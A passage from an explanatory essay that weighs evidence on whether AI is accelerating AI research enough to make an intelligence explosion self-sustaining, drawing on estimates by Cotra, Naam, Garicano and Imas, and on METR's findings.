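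Twelvefold is not absurd, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten.

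Cotra's calculation assumes that *σ* is 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If research labour and large experiments were perfect complements, extra labour alone could not have doubled the pace, so METR's finding is some evidence against that extreme case, provided METR is right about the cause and AI did not also make the experiments cheaper.

Naam is much more sceptical. In September, before METR's report, he estimated that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The shortfall is much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation, where 9% would have to rise to 15%. Naam also cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, which show that its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at around 15 minutes, whereas test results suggested that the best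 of them should achieve that rate on four-hour coding tasks. The two sets of tasks are different, but the models clearly did much worse on real research than on the tests.

These records are a good reason to doubt that AI could soon run the whole research process alone. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, because an assistant that often needs help can still save a lot of time. Running more assistants may not be enough to automate the whole process. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps solve many problems sooner, but does less and less to make harder problems solvable.

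*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

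This is compatible with METR's result, because METR measured progress per year, while Garicano and Imas compared progress with spending. If a company makes twice as much progress in a year but spends four times as much, progress has sped up and each unit of progress costs twice as much. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but running AI assistants also takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar objection to METR's study, that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing faster than its models' abilities.

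Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions three other explanations for the doubled pace: a one-time jump, flaws in the tests, and a shift towards training by trial and error. On the other side, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. Patel argues that in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers it can check.

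METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the study. The pace of progress could double even if the loop of AI improving AI is still too weak to sustain itself. To tell whether the loop is self-sustaining, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, apart from the effects of growth in staff and computing power. The companies publish very little of that data.
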